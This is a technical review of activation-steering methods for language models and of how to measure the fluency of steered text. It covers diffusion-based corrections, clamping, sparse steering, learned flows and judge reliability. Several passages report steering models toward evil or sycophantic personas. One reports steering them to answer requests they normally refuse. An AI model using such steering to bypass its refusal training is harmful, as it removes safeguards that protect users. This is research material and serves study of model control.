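A penalty computed from token probabilities can miss steering that makes the model write "carrot" where the sentence needs "of". Instead of using such a penalty, some methods correct the activation after steering, limit how far or how often steering moves it, or learn how to move it rather than adding a fixed vector.

Any method that cancels part of the intervention will probably improve fluency, but so will lowering the steering strength α, which takes no extra work. A correction is useful only if the text expresses more of the concept than it would under weaker steering at the same fluency.

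### Adding noise to a steered activation, then removing it

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026; not the Luo and colleagues who steered attention queries) built a correction from a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by gradually removing noise. They recorded a billion activations from a middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web pages, then trained a network called the Generative Latent Prior (GLP) to turn random noise into activations like the recorded ones.

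During training, the program mixes a recorded activation z₀ with random noise ε:

z(t) = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

The noise level t lies between 0 (no noise) and 1 (only noise). The network receives z(t) and t and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate an activation, the program starts with pure noise and moves against the predicted direction in small steps until t reaches 0.

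The program adds αv to the activation as usual, then rescales each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. To correct the steered activation, it mixes in noise at t = 0.5, so denoising starts partway. GLP then removes the noise, and the program undoes the rescaling and passes the activation to the next layer. GLP has only learned to produce ordinary activations, so it replaces whatever the noise hid with ordinary values.

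A simplified case shows what the noise level does. Suppose that ordinary activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ along some direction, and that steering pushes an activation in this direction. Adding noise and removing it perfectly then preserves this fraction of the push:

(1 − t)σ / √((1 − t)²σ² + t²)

| Noise level t | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
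| 0.25 | 29% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 71% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 32% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 11% | 32% |

The correction removes most of a push along directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary and little of it along directions in which they vary a lot, whereas lowering α shrinks the push equally in all directions. But if ordinary activations vary little along the concept's direction, which seems likely for a rare concept, the correction removes the steering too. At t = 1, the result is a random ordinary activation, unrelated to the concept or the prompt.

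The noise also hides information about the prompt. In the simplified case with σ = 1 and t = 0.5, an activation keeps 71% of its original value and gains a random part of about the same size. Real activations have more structure than a normal distribution, so GLP can recover more of the hidden information. Luo and colleagues checked this by applying the procedure to nearly every token of ordinary text without steering. It raised the cross-entropy of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.051, or about 5% higher perplexity. Reconstructing the same activations with a sparse autoencoder raised cross-entropy by 0.198.

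### Concept and fluency after the correction

Luo and colleagues varied the steering strength with and without the correction and plotted concept scores against fluency for sparse-autoencoder features, persona vectors (evil, sycophantic or hallucinating), and difference-of-means sentiment vectors. In all three settings, steering with the correction produced higher concept scores at the same fluency. The table gives pairs of strengths that produced equal or similar fluency on the 8B models.

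| Steering vector | Strength, uncorrected | Strength, corrected | Fluency, uncorrected | Fluency, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 of 2 | 0.65 of 2 |
| Evil persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

For sentiment, the fluency measure is a negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. The persona strengths are raw multipliers, while the others are relative to the average activation length.

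GLP could tolerate higher strengths without giving better control, simply by removing part of the push. If it kept 71% of the push, a strength of 3.0 would amount to 2.1 and a strength of 1.6 to 1.1, which are close to the uncorrected strengths in the table. The curves are better evidence. The uncorrected curve already includes weaker steering and still has lower concept scores at the same fluency, so GLP does keep more control. It helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation, where the text is often already poor.

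In one sentiment example, the model had to continue the text "as a young child,". With uncorrected steering, it kept repeating "I was a very good student". With the correction, it wrote about being fascinated by the story of a little girl. Negative log-likelihood, like perplexity, can miss such loops, so matching texts on it may understate the correction's benefit.

The curves measure only concept and fluency, not whether the model answers the question. In another example, the researchers asked the base model to solve a cubic equation while steering it toward proper nouns and dates. It listed multiple-choice options without the correction, and invented a history of a "supercomputer equation" published in 1983 with it. The corrected text is easier to read and shows more of the concept, but neither text solves the equation.

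The researchers also trained GLPs of different sizes on activations from a 1B Llama model. GLPs trained with more computation modelled the activations better and brought larger improvements in both the concept and fluency scores of strongly steered text. If the benefit came only from shrinking the push or adding noise, it shouldn't depend so much on how well the GLP has learned the distribution. The result is therefore fairly direct evidence that off-distribution activations cause some of the damage, but it is limited because each version was tested on only 100 continuations of 20 tokens, which are too short to show many repetitive loops.

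GLP corrects each token's activation separately, without using the prompt or the other tokens, so it can't correct an ordinary activation that is wrong for its context. For the 8B model, the correction also takes roughly eight times as much computation as the language model itself, because the GLP has 3.4 billion parameters and runs 19 times per token. Luo and colleagues compared it only with uncorrected steering, so a correction that needs less computation might work just as well.

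Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, supplied some of the missing information by training a similar network that also receives a text description, such as "Be helpful". Their method uses no steering vector. It runs the original activation partway back toward noise under a description of the source, then forward again under a description of the target. An edit strength between 0 and 1 sets how far back it goes. Because the method adds no random noise, it would return nearly the original activation if both descriptions were the same. It had the highest persona scores on all three models tested, but these scores were averaged only over answers with a coherence above 40, so collapsed answers don't lower them.

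The correction can also be built into the language model. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) trained models that keep only the strongest features before each feed-forward layer, which may discard unusual components added by steering. In a test modelled on GLP's, the highest concept score was about 0.23, against 0.18 for an ordinary model, and fluency fell more slowly. Both scores are low, and the new models needed about seven to nine times as much training text to predict text as well as ordinary ones.

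### Restoring the length, clamping and penalizing repetition

Much cheaper corrections are common. *A Coin Flip Per Token* combines three of them. The first rescales the steered activation h̃ to the length of the original activation h:

h̃ ← h̃ · ‖h‖ / ‖h̃‖

For example, adding 5 to the first coordinate of (3, 4) gives (8, 4), which the guard rescales to about (4.5, 2.2). Von Rütte and colleagues used the same step, which keeps the state short enough for later blocks to change it. If those blocks add (0, 2), the unguarded state becomes (8, 6) and the guarded state becomes (4.5, 4.2), where the second coordinate is closer to its original size relative to the first. Later blocks can repair some of the damage this way, but they can also undo the steering.

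Clamping limits how far the activation can extend along the steering vector. For a unit vector v, the program computes s = h̃·v and, if s is outside a chosen range, here 0 to 40, moves the activation along v until s reaches the nearest limit. For the emotion vectors on Gemma 2 2B, α was 30 or 35, so the upper limit could take effect when the unsteered activation's component along v was above 10 or 5, respectively. On Llama 3.1 8B, α was 2 or 2.5, so that limit would rarely have had an effect.

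The third guard is a repetition penalty, which acts on the logits instead of the activation. In its usual form, a penalty of 1.1 divides the positive logit of every token that has already appeared by 1.1, so a logit of 11 becomes 10. The experiments used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which multiplies differences between logits by ten, so a reduction of 1 divides the token's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even a small penalty can therefore strongly discourage loops at this temperature.

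The researchers switched all three guards on and off together while reducing toxicity in Gemma 2 2B. With the guards on, perplexity fell from about 82 to 30, and repeated sequences of three or four words became about a third as common. The test doesn't separate the guards' effects. The repetition penalty could account for most of the drop in repetition, but the cause of the lower perplexity is harder to guess.

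The guards may also weaken the steering, which could explain part of the gain in fluency. Restoring the length shrinks the added vector along with everything else, and clamping can remove part of it. The researchers argue that the steering is no weaker, because they apply it identically in both conditions, but they don't report toxicity scores for either one.

### Steering a random share of the tokens

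The main proposal in *A Coin Flip Per Token* is to steer each token with probability p and leave the rest alone. These are the results on Gemma 2 2B, where α stayed the same for all values of p:

| p | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the effect on toxicity by only 10% but the effect on fear by 57%, so for fear, a lower p mostly amounts to steering less. On the toxicity task, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with p, so much of the steering at high p seems to add damage without much benefit.

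Steering every token at a lower α might have avoided the same damage. When the researchers steered every token and varied α, the behavioural effect also levelled off at high α, while perplexity rose sharply. They state that sparse steering gives better fluency for the same behavioural effect, but their main comparisons keep α fixed. A stricter test would compare sparse steering with steering every token at a lower α that has the same effect.

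They also found that the best α rises as p falls, and a stronger push on fewer tokens could do more harm. In the earlier example, "carrot" replaces "of" with a probability of 0.28 at α = 4 but only about 0.0006 at α = 2. Steering half the tokens at α = 4 would cause this error more than 200 times as often as steering all of them at α = 2. The example ignores any recovery during the unsteered tokens, and that recovery might be the main advantage of leaving gaps.

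The position of the steered tokens may matter as much as their number. The researchers also tried steering only the opening tokens of a random share of the texts. Steering the first 32 tokens in 90% of texts affected 27% of all tokens and reduced toxicity by 0.230. Steering 29% of tokens at random reduced it by 0.193, although random steering did better at some other shares. Stopping PPLM's updates after 20 tokens similarly prevented much of its looping.

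None of this tests very strong control, because the researchers set α just below the point where perplexity began to rise sharply.

### Setting the strength from the target distribution

A fixed α pushes an activation equally hard whether or not it already shows the target behaviour. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, instead compute α separately for each token and layer. They first collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour, and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. They then choose the largest α for which

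d(h + αv) ≤ ε

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x is from the mean relative to the usual variation in that direction. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the target activations lie. The condition is a quadratic inequality in α, so the program can solve it with a formula.

In one dimension, suppose the target activations have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, with ε = 2 and v = 1. An activation at 0 gets α = 6, one at 5 gets α = 1, and one at 7 gets α = −1, which moves it back. All three end up at 6. The rule therefore moves every activation to the far edge of the target region, where ordinary examples of the behaviour are rare. With more dimensions, the steering line may miss the region. The program then returns the α that brings the activation closest to the region, but the activation stays outside it.

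The limit covers only some of the ways an activation can be unusual. Vogels and colleagues compute distances using only a few directions, which contain 40% of the activations' variance, so an activation can be abnormal in the other directions without affecting α. They also fit the distribution to the last token of each prompt but apply it to every token the model generates. An activation that correctly leads to "of" might be far from that distribution for harmless reasons.

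They tested the method on six models and three open-ended tasks. The control score is the share of previously unsuccessful answers that steering corrects, and it is negative if steering makes the answers worse overall. The table gives averages over all models and tasks. MERA, another adaptive method, pushes an activation until a linear score reaches a threshold.

| Method | Control score | Perplexity |
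|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed α = 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed α = 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

In-Distribution Steering gives much more control than a fixed α, but slightly higher perplexity. On Gemma 2 2B, it also steered more strongly on average, with a mean strength over all layers and tokens between 0.12 and 0.33, depending on the task, compared with 0.08 for the fixed α = 1. Raising the fixed α to 1.5 lowered average control, so stronger steering isn't enough by itself. But two fixed strengths are too few to show the best trade-off between control and perplexity a fixed vector could achieve.

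The advantage also depends on the task. When the aim was to make models answer requests they would normally refuse, the simpler method, a fixed α = 1, did about as well as In-Distribution Steering (average control score 0.84 versus 0.86) and had lower perplexity (5.1 versus 5.8).

In-Distribution Steering produces more fluent text than MERA on the same task because it steers less. On Gemma 2 2B, its average strength was 0.12 against MERA's 0.28, and its perplexity was 7.9 against 18.1. In one example, MERA's output broke down into fragments such as "amphe" and "for the", while In-Distribution Steering gave a readable answer. Weaker steering also improved control here, with a score of 0.92 against MERA's 0.01, since a collapsed response rarely counts as an answer. However, MERA was at a disadvantage because Vogels and colleagues had set its threshold on a spam-filtering task.

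Stronger control requires a higher ε. Raising ε on Gemma 2 2B improved control slightly, but the researchers didn't measure fluency in that test, so it doesn't show whether the 95% limit is what keeps the text fluent or how quickly fluency falls beyond it.

### Replacing the vector with a learned flow

A single vector moves every activation in the same direction. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replace it with a small network that recomputes the direction as the activation moves. Their method, FLAS, takes N steps of the form

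h ← h + (T/N) · u(h, t, concept)

The network u receives the current activations, the time t and a text description of the concept. The total flow time T acts as the steering strength. If u always returned the same vector v, the method would be ordinary steering with α = T. The standard version takes three steps and adds about 50% to the time per token on Gemma 2 2B.

The training loss has two terms:

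loss = cross-entropy on example answers + 0.1 · similarity between concepts

The example answers respond to a prompt and show the concept. The second term is the average cosine similarity between the directions that u produces for different concepts, so it keeps those directions apart. The loss has no KL term and makes no comparison with the unsteered model. The network learns fluency from the example answers, much as a model does in conditional pretraining. As with KL-then-steer, the training texts are clean, so the network isn't trained to leave a loop.

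In training, T varies randomly between 0.5 and 2 while the example answer stays the same, so the loss doesn't require a longer flow to express the concept more strongly, or to stay fluent beyond T = 2. In practice, longer flows did both fairly well. On Gemma 2 2B, with concepts that weren't in the training data, the concept score kept rising and reached 1.33 out of 2 at T = 4. Fluency there was about 0.85 out of 2, compared with 1 for the unsteered answers printed in the paper.

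Without the second term, fluency at T = 4 was only about 0.2, and the concept score peaked near 1.05 at around T = 1.5 before declining. The second term therefore prevented most of the collapse, even though it doesn't measure fluency. Jin and colleagues explain that it stops the network from settling early in training on one direction for all concepts. Without it, a longer flow would push every activation further in that shared direction, which could damage the text without adding much of the concept.

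The path bends early and then straightens. In a ten-step version, the early steps had cosine similarities below 0.25 with the later ones, which had similarities above 0.7 with each other. The bend seems to help, because a one-step version scored 0.84 on the harmonic mean of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.02 for three steps. After the bend, a larger T mainly moves the activation further in roughly the same direction, as a larger α would. FLAS may therefore also collapse at some T above 4, the highest value tested.

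At T = 2, FLAS scored higher on this measure than a prompt asking for the concept, with 1.02 against 0.76 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.11 against 1.09 on the 9B version. Yang and colleagues later tested FLAS independently on the 2B model. The table gives changes from the unsteered model on English prompts, on scales from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a learned vector that acts on all layers with a different strength for each token.

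| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS, T = 2.5 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

FLAS gains over three times as much of the concept as the difference-of-means vector and loses less fluency, so its better fluency clearly doesn't come from weaker steering. Its largest loss is in relevance. A-PSR does better than FLAS on all three measures, and prompting achieves nearly as much control with about a tenth of the fluency loss.

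FLAS also transferred poorly to other languages. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, its concept gain fell to 0.47 and its fluency loss rose to 0.28. FLAS kept 43% of its overall improvement, the lowest share among the 13 methods compared, while prompting kept all of its own. Yang and colleagues trained FLAS on 500 concepts instead of the roughly 16,000 in the original study, which may have made its results worse. Jin and colleagues had found that performance on new concepts kept improving as they added training concepts.

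## Tests of steering at increasing strength, and how fluency should be measured

Whether a penalty or correction seems to work depends on how researchers measure fluency, and many use perplexity. Ajwani and colleagues reported that their fluency term greatly reduced perplexity, and Vogels and colleagues compared In-Distribution Steering with fixed-strength steering at perplexities of 4.7 and 4.3. However, in a larger comparison of steering with prompting and fine-tuning, Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and ratings of fluency.

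### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same concepts

The comparison covered three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and SmolLM3-3B. Each model came in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests. The goal was to make a model write about one of 60 concepts, such as golf or lungs, after a prompt like "Describe a place". For every combination of model, method and concept, the researchers generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens, and a larger model, OLMo2-32B, rated each from 0 to 2.

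Three of the methods used activation steering, none with a fluency penalty. CAA adds a difference-of-means vector, ITI uses the direction found by a classifier, and Linear AcT fits a linear map that makes activations for texts without the concept resemble activations for texts with it. For prompting, the researchers put a sentence such as "You are an expert of X" before the request. For fine-tuning, they trained a small add-on on 400 sentences about the concept.

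On the base models, steering that successfully added the concept greatly reduced fluency and relevance, at least partly because the text repeated itself. CAA had the best balance of the three steering methods. Prompting and fine-tuning did better than all three on both concept and fluency.

On the instruction-tuned models, steering failed in the opposite way. The answers followed the prompt, but the concept score was barely higher than without steering, and most of the text was indistinguishable from unsteered text. Measuring only fluency would not reveal this failure, because fluency stayed close to the maximum score of 2.

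Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models much harder to steer. But they compare one result per method and model, not a range of strengths, so the steering may have been too weak for the instruction-tuned models. Fan and colleagues and *Steering at the Source* report results that suggest this is at least part of the explanation. Both used instruction-tuned models, and in both cases stronger steering first changed the text and then ruined it.

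The ranking reversed when the goal was to remove a concept rather than add one. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning, often by a wide margin. A possible reason is that the provocation may counteract an instruction to be polite in the same prompt, while a steering vector changes the activations directly. The fluency ratings cover only the task of adding concepts, so it is unclear whether removing a concept damages fluency less.

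### Why loops score well on perplexity

To test simpler measures of fluency, Macocco and colleagues averaged the fluency ratings for each of 48 combinations of model and method, counting no intervention as a method. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between these averages and each simpler measure. This correlation is 1 if two measures put the combinations in the same order, and 0 if one doesn't consistently rise or fall with the other. The correlation with fluency was 0 for perplexity, which they measured with a separate model, and 0.81 for the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words.

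Perplexity fails because it averages over all tokens, and a repeated token is very easy to predict. Suppose that the measuring model gives each token of an ordinary text a probability of 0.1, each token of gibberish 0.001, and each token inside a loop 0.95. Different texts then have these perplexities:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary throughout | 10 |
| One tenth ordinary, then a loop | 1.3 |
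| Gibberish throughout | 1,000 |
| One third gibberish, then a loop | 10.3 |

The loop scores far better than the ordinary text. The last text is entirely unreadable, but it scores almost the same as the ordinary text because its two faults cancel out.

Perplexity can also penalize good text. The printed example with the highest perplexity, 50.3, is "What is the sound of the carrot?", a well-formed question that is short and unexpected. The fine-tuned models also scored badly because they wrote in an ornate style with unusual words. Steering toward a subject that doesn't fit the prompt should raise perplexity too, because the text is unexpected even if it is well written.

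Both very low and very high perplexity can indicate a problem, so a comparison with normal text is more informative than the raw number. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the cross-entropy of each steered response with that of the unsteered model's own response to the same prompt, both computed under the unsteered model. A steered value far below this baseline would suggest a loop. The comparison would still miss a mixture like the one in the last row of the table.

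### How far to trust the type-token ratio and the judge

The correlation of 0.81 probably makes the type-token ratio look like a better measure of fluency than it is. The judge's instructions give repetitive text as an example of what deserves a fluency score of 0, so some of the agreement arises because both measures penalize repetition. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur. The instruction-tuned models typically wrote shorter texts and had the highest fluency, so length may account for some of the correlation. Since the 48 data points are averages over thousands of texts, the result doesn't show how well the ratio ranks individual texts.

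The type-token ratio can miss incoherent text, since a list of random words scores the maximum of 1 if no word repeats. It worked in Macocco and colleagues' study because the steered models mostly failed by repeating themselves. The researchers caution that it may not be sensitive enough for future methods that do subtler damage.

The judge is imperfect too. The researchers rated 1,200 of the texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one, and measured their agreement with the judge by linear kappa. Linear kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, and a two-point difference between ratings counts twice as much as a one-point difference.

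| Rating | Kappa | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 0.78 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Follows the prompt | 0.46 | 817 | 326 | 45 |

For fluency, the judge gave the same score as the human rater in about 85% of cases. Most texts get the same score, so a lot of agreement would occur by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only 0.62. On a shared set of 30 texts, the human raters agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.82 over all the ratings.

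Noise in the judge's ratings can't explain their zero correlation with perplexity, because the same ratings correlate strongly with the type-token ratio. A shared bias is harder to rule out. For instance, a judge that penalises repetition too heavily would favour the type-token ratio over perplexity.

Kappa was low for following the prompt because the judge gave 2 and the human gave 1 in 176 cases, mostly when the model had restated the request instead of carrying it out. For example, when asked to explain a belief, the model defined the word "belief". A judge that accepts such answers will underestimate how often a steered model loses track of the prompt.

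### Consequences for penalties based on likelihood

Choosing the penalty weight that gives the lowest perplexity may produce text that loops. Comparisons between methods have the same problem. In the tests of In-Distribution Steering, the difference between perplexities of 4.7 and 4.3 could mean that its text was slightly less fluent or slightly less repetitive. Ajwani and colleagues' result is more reliable, because the share of distinct words also rose when they added their fluency term.

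Using likelihood inside the loss is riskier still, because an optimizer will actively look for predictable text. The penalty that Cardoso and colleagues added to their prompt search, the average cross-entropy of the text, has this weakness. A KL penalty partly avoids it. For a steered distribution p and an unsteered distribution q,

KL(p ‖ q) = cross-entropy of p under q − entropy of p

The first term is the expected log-perplexity of the next steered token under the unsteered model. Because the steered model's entropy is subtracted from this term, the penalty also increases when steering removes variety. Suppose the unsteered model gives each of ten words a probability of 1/10. If the steered model does too, the cross-entropy and the entropy are both 2.3, and the divergence is 0. If the steered model always produces the same one of the ten, the cross-entropy is still 2.3 and the perplexity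 is still 10, but the entropy is 0, so the divergence rises to 2.3.

The finding about perplexity therefore doesn't apply directly to KL penalties. A KL penalty can discourage the loss of variety that leads to a loop, but it has little effect once the unsteered model also assigns the repeated word a high probability.

Macocco and colleagues suggest adding the type-token ratio to the objective when training a steering method. The ratio is based on word counts, so it has no useful gradient with respect to the activations, but it could still be used by a method that only needs a score for each finished response, such as Entesari and colleagues' search. On its own, the ratio would reward lists of unrelated words. Combining it with a KL penalty might work better, since such lists are very unlikely under the unsteered model. Macocco and colleagues didn't test any version of the idea.

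### The range of strengths that works

Fan and colleagues count a steered response as a success if it shows the concept and still answers the prompt coherently. A response is under-steered if the concept is missing and over-steered if the answer is incoherent. They generated 1.4 million responses from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts, and 45 strengths for difference-of-means vectors and 18 for classifier weights. Neither method of producing the vectors includes a fluency penalty. GPT-5-nano labeled the responses, and its labels agreed with human labels on a sample of 600 at a kappa of 0.83.

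As the strength increased, under-steering became steadily rarer and over-steering steadily more common, and the success rate was low even at its peak. These are the averages over all the strengths tested:

| Model | Difference of means | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.1% | 18.4% |

The averages depend on which strengths the researchers chose, so they don't necessarily show the best result a user could get. They also exclude cases where the unsteered answer already showed the concept.

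A steering strength that works in one setting does not reliably work in another. The range of usable strengths varies a lot between concepts and less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in α takes responses from under-steered to over-steered, while for others the usable range is wide. The size of α needed also depends on the type of vector and the model. Classifier weights needed an α more than 20 times smaller on Llama than on the other two models.

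Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were the hardest to control. Difference-of-means vectors succeeded 9% to 12% of the time on these, compared with 21% to 30% on discourse features such as asking a clarifying question. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. The study rated responses from 0 to 4 on concept, instruction-following and fluency, then combined the ratings in a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. For personality traits on Gemma 2 9B, difference-of-means steering scored 3.10 when the target was a general trait such as autonomy, but 0.05 when it was a specific word such as "self-authored". A prompt asking for the word scored 3.17.

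The combined score peaked at a moderate steering strength for general traits. When the target was a specific word, stronger steering often made the text worse without producing the word, so there was almost no useful range of strengths for a fluency penalty to preserve. None of the vectors had an explicit fluency penalty, but one kind, trained on pairs of good and bad answers, scored much higher on specific words (2.12).

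If a penalty or correction only weakens the push, the successful range will move to higher values of α, but the peak success rate won't rise. A higher peak therefore indicates that the penalty or correction does more than weaken the push.

Fan and colleagues also found that over-steering can be detected within the first six generated tokens. They trained a classifier to predict the outcome by comparing the steered and unsteered models' activations on the same text at four of those tokens. It recognised 87% to 93% of over-steered responses. The first two tokens supplied more than 75% of the information it used with difference-of-means vectors. The direction in which the activations had moved mattered more than the distance.

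Over-steering can therefore usually be detected before the text starts to loop, which is encouraging for penalties that act on the first few tokens. But the classifier also receives the steering strength as an input, so it may succeed partly by associating large values with over-steering. A version without that input still worked to some extent, even on a type of vector absent from its training data.

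The prediction also makes it possible to find a good strength with less computation. Fully generating only the 20 most promising candidates for each prompt and concept achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search, with about 11% as many generated tokens.

### Damage that knowledge and instruction tests miss

*Steering at the Source* reports steering Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward six personas, including evil, humorous and defeatist ones, without a fluency penalty. GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for persona and for coherence. Coherence fell faster when the researchers amplified a persona than when they suppressed one, probably because the unsteered models rarely write in such extreme styles.

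On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at strengths where answers to open questions had become incoherent. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so errors can't build up over a long text, and the model is marked correct as long as it ranks the right letter above the other three. MMLU can therefore show that steering hasn't damaged the model's knowledge, but it doesn't test whether the model can still write fluently.

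Perplexity was misleading in a different way on Qwen, where it rose by a similar amount in both steering directions even though coherence fell much more in one. On Llama, it followed coherence more closely. Scores on an instruction-following test also fell only at higher steering strengths.

In one example, Qwen was asked how to recycle household items, with a prompt that already told it to be funny. Without steering, the answer scored 87.9 for humour and 78.3 for coherence. Steering at α = 1 raised humour by 3 points and lowered coherence by 33. The steered answer is a jumble of film references and unfinished jokes, but its vocabulary is varied and it doesn't get stuck repeating itself. It would probably score as fluent on the type-token ratio, which can detect repetition but miss this kind of collapse.

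Human raters agreed with the judge on coherence in 91.7% of comparisons. But each comparison paired an answer that had scored above 80 with one that had scored 10 to 30, so the test shows only that the judge can distinguish an incoherent answer from a good one. It is less certain that the judge can distinguish answers that are closer in coherence.

### Steering a few attention heads

The researchers suspected that a vector taken from the residual stream carries unrelated information along with the persona, since every earlier layer has added something to the stream. They therefore looked for the components that produce the persona. In each model they found one attention layer whose output changed the persona direction sharply, and they scored each head i in it by a dot product:

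s(i) = (head i's contribution to the persona vector) · (the layer's whole persona vector)

The same three heads scored highest for all six personas. Switching off the high-scoring heads in this layer and two others in Qwen largely removed the persona but left coherence and MMLU scores stable.

To compare places to steer, the researchers varied the strength at each one and recorded the highest average persona score they could reach with a coherence of at least 80. Control counts only while the text remains coherent, so a method can't score well just by steering less. The table shows the scores for three of the cases in which they amplified a persona.

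| Where the vector was added | Humorous, Qwen | Defeatist, Llama | Hallucinating, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward part | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Output of the attention layer | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |

Steering the three heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The exceptions on Llama were amplifying the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. For humour on Qwen, steering the heads gave twice the score of the next best location.

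This is good evidence that the location of steering affects the trade-off, but it doesn't prove that unrelated information in the vector causes the damage. Steering a few heads also changes the residual stream in fewer directions, which could itself be less harmful. The choice of heads matters, because adding heads that push against the persona lowered Qwen's humour score from 60.7 to 41.1. In two larger models, such heads were in several layers instead of one, so the method may be harder to apply to those models.

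### Failures that short outputs can hide

A longer text has more chances to go wrong. In the earlier example with α = 3, the chance of at least one stray "carrot" is 27% over 20 positions where the sentence needs "of", 79% over 100 and 98% over 256. A test with 20-token continuations, such as the one used to compare diffusion models of different sizes, could therefore miss most of the loops that would occur in an answer of normal length.

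Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, criticise earlier work for mostly generating responses shorter than 128 tokens. They generated responses of up to 256 tokens from two OLMo 2 models, steering toward hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity and unfaithfulness to a source. They added four kinds of steering vector without a fluency penalty. Coherence generally fell as the steering grew stronger.

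The responses also became more alike. To measure this, the researchers compressed each set of responses, since a set with many repeated phrases compresses well. Diversity across responses fell with steering strength in seven of eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as strong as −0.93, while diversity within each response often changed little. Scoring responses one at a time can't detect this problem. Macocco and colleagues also found that continuations resembled each other more when the concept score was high, though texts about the same subject will always be somewhat alike.

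Deshpande and colleagues also tested whether steered responses were good enough to train a classifier that detects hallucinated answers. They then tested the classifier on real answers. When the training responses came from a difference-of-means vector at a strength of 0.4, the classifier scored 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a strength of 0.7, the score dropped to 0.653. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, classifiers tended to be worse when the training responses expressed the concept more strongly (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57). This test measures more than fluency, but it is useful because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the text.

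They say that 256 tokens expose failures that appear only in longer text, but they didn't run a shorter version for comparison. Macocco and colleagues found that extending their continuations from 100 to 300 tokens made a negligible difference to the relative results. Both could be right, because strong steering often causes a loop well within 100 tokens, so extra length adds nothing. By the arithmetic above, length should matter most at moderate strengths, where the first mistake may come late.

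Steering can also change response length. In Deshpande and colleagues' tests, stronger steering mostly shortened responses from the 7B model and lengthened those from the 32B model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steering toward compassion with one method lengthened responses from about 360 to 1,000 tokens at α of 4 or more, while two other methods kept them at or below the normal length. Because the type-token ratio falls as responses get longer, researchers can compare it fairly only after cutting the responses to the same length.

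Longer tasks also reveal mistakes in fluent text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models while they summarised conversations, news and scientific articles in up to 50, 150 and 300 tokens respectively. The researchers used difference-of-means vectors at strengths from −5 to 5, with no fluency penalty. Quality fell beyond a strength of 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the target. When steered toward positive sentiment, for example, they added happy events that weren't in the article. At higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. Toxicity vectors did serious damage above a strength of 1, perhaps because they work against the models' safety training.

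Perplexity and fluency ratings would not reliably reveal the invented facts, because the sentences are well written. Detecting them requires comparing the text with the source.

Braun and colleagues got the best balance of control and quality by combining moderate steering with prompting for the same behavior. On Gemma 3 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with the prompt changed sentiment about as much as steering alone did at 1.5. They also tried skipping steering at tokens where the activation already resembled the target more than the average example did. This reduced the damage but also weakened control.

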